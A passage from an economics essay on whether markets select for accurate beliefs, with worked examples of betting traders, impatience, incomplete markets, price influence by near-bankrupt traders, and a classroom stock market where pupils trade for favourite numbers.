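In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni showed that when traders choose how much to save, those who predict accurately drive out equally patient traders who do not. Blume and Easley extended this work in 2006. They showed that attitudes to risk don't determine who survives if traders can bet on everything that might happen and the total supply of goods stays within fixed limits.

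To see why, suppose two equally patient and equally wealthy traders can bet on a long series of coin tosses. They keep trading until neither can gain from another bet. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities they gave in advance to the series that actually occurs, and c₁ and c₂ are the amounts they then consume, trade leads to roughly

p₁ · u₁′(c₁) = p₂ · u₂′(c₂),

where u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption. If the first trader gave the actual series a much higher probability than the second did, the second must have a much higher u′. Since extra consumption adds more utility to someone who has little, this means that the second trader consumes much less.

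Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The first trader knows this, while the second thinks the coin is fair. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the series is about 7.5 times as probable under the first trader's belief as under the second's. If both have logarithmic utility, she consumes about 7.5 times as much as he does. If both have the householder's square-root utility, she consumes about 56 times as much. The second trader loses his share with either utility function, though the function's shape affects how fast.

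These proofs cover fewer cases than Friedman's claim. They require, for example, that the traders be equally patient. Suppose the accurate trader values consumption in the next round at 95% of consumption now, while the other values it at 98%. The accurate trader's better forecasts improve her relative position by about 2% a round, but her impatience worsens it by about 3%, so the trader with the wrong belief ends up with nearly everything.

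Traders also have to be able to bet on everything they disagree about. Blume and Easley showed that when they cannot, a wrong belief may be an advantage. A trader who overrates an asset may save more to buy it, and end up richer than someone who judged it correctly and saved less.

All the traders in these models maximise expected utility from the start. The proofs show which beliefs and degrees of patience survive among maximisers, but they do not compare maximisers with people who follow some other rule. Competition will probably remove people who keep making expensive bets on false beliefs, but it will also remove some maximisers, including everyone who maximises expected money in the 60% bet.

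### Traders with little money left

Leonid Kogan and his colleagues showed in 2006 that traders with wrong beliefs can still affect prices noticeably after their share of the wealth has become negligible. Their influence depends on how they invest the little they have left, which they may concentrate on events that other traders think very unlikely.

Consider a market in tickets that pay 1 if there is a slump next year and tickets that pay 1 if there isn't. There are equal numbers of each, and every trader divides her money between them in proportion to how likely she thinks each event is, as someone with logarithmic utility would. Traders with 99% of the money think the chance of a slump is 1%. A gloomy trader with the remaining 1% of the money thinks it is 50%. The price of a slump ticket is the average of these beliefs, weighted by wealth:

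0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0149.

Without the gloomy trader, the ticket that pays out in a slump would cost 0.01. With 1% of the money, he raises that price by almost 50% but lowers the price of the other ticket only from 0.99 to about 0.985. Whether he still matters depends on what someone is buying. A company that wants cover against a slump pays much more because of him, while someone who buys both kinds of ticket pays the same total as before.

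### A classroom stock market

The 2026 exchange about whether training makes AI systems care about outcomes also touched on how far such selection reaches. The commenter who had answered Yudkowsky described a play stock market in a class of teenagers. The teenagers want the ticker to show their favourite funny numbers, such as 67, 69 or 666, and none of them cares about finishing with a lot of pretend money. The usual argument for coherent prices assumes that traders want money, so the commenter expected this market to be full of obvious arbitrage opportunities that nobody took.

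Another participant replied that pupils who trade for funny prices will soon run out of money. Pupils whose methods make money, for whatever reason, will then do most of the trading. On this view, markets push prices towards coherence even if no trader is trying to be coherent.

Suppose a share will pay 50 when the game ends, and three pupils with 3,000 between them hold its price at 67 by buying from anyone who will sell. After buying 44 shares, they can't afford another and can no longer control the price. At the end they get back 2,200, a loss of 748. Gode and Sunder's random bidders could not lose money this way, because a program prevented them from trading at a loss.

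The reply convincingly explains who will set prices in a long game. But the three pupils may have maximised expected utility perfectly throughout. If their utility is the number of minutes the ticker shows 67, they spent their money on exactly what they wanted. Running out of money doesn't make them want it, so a prediction that everyone in the class will come to care about wealth would be wrong.

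The reply also works only if somebody has shares to sell and there is enough time for the losses to add up. A pupil who has no shares could borrow two, sell them at 67, and plan to buy them back at 50. If the others push the price to 666 first and the lender wants the shares back, she needs 1,332. If she started with 1,000, she has only 1,134 after the sale, so she runs out of money before they do. And if the teacher gives everyone a fresh 1,000 at the start of each lesson, the odd prices can return every week.
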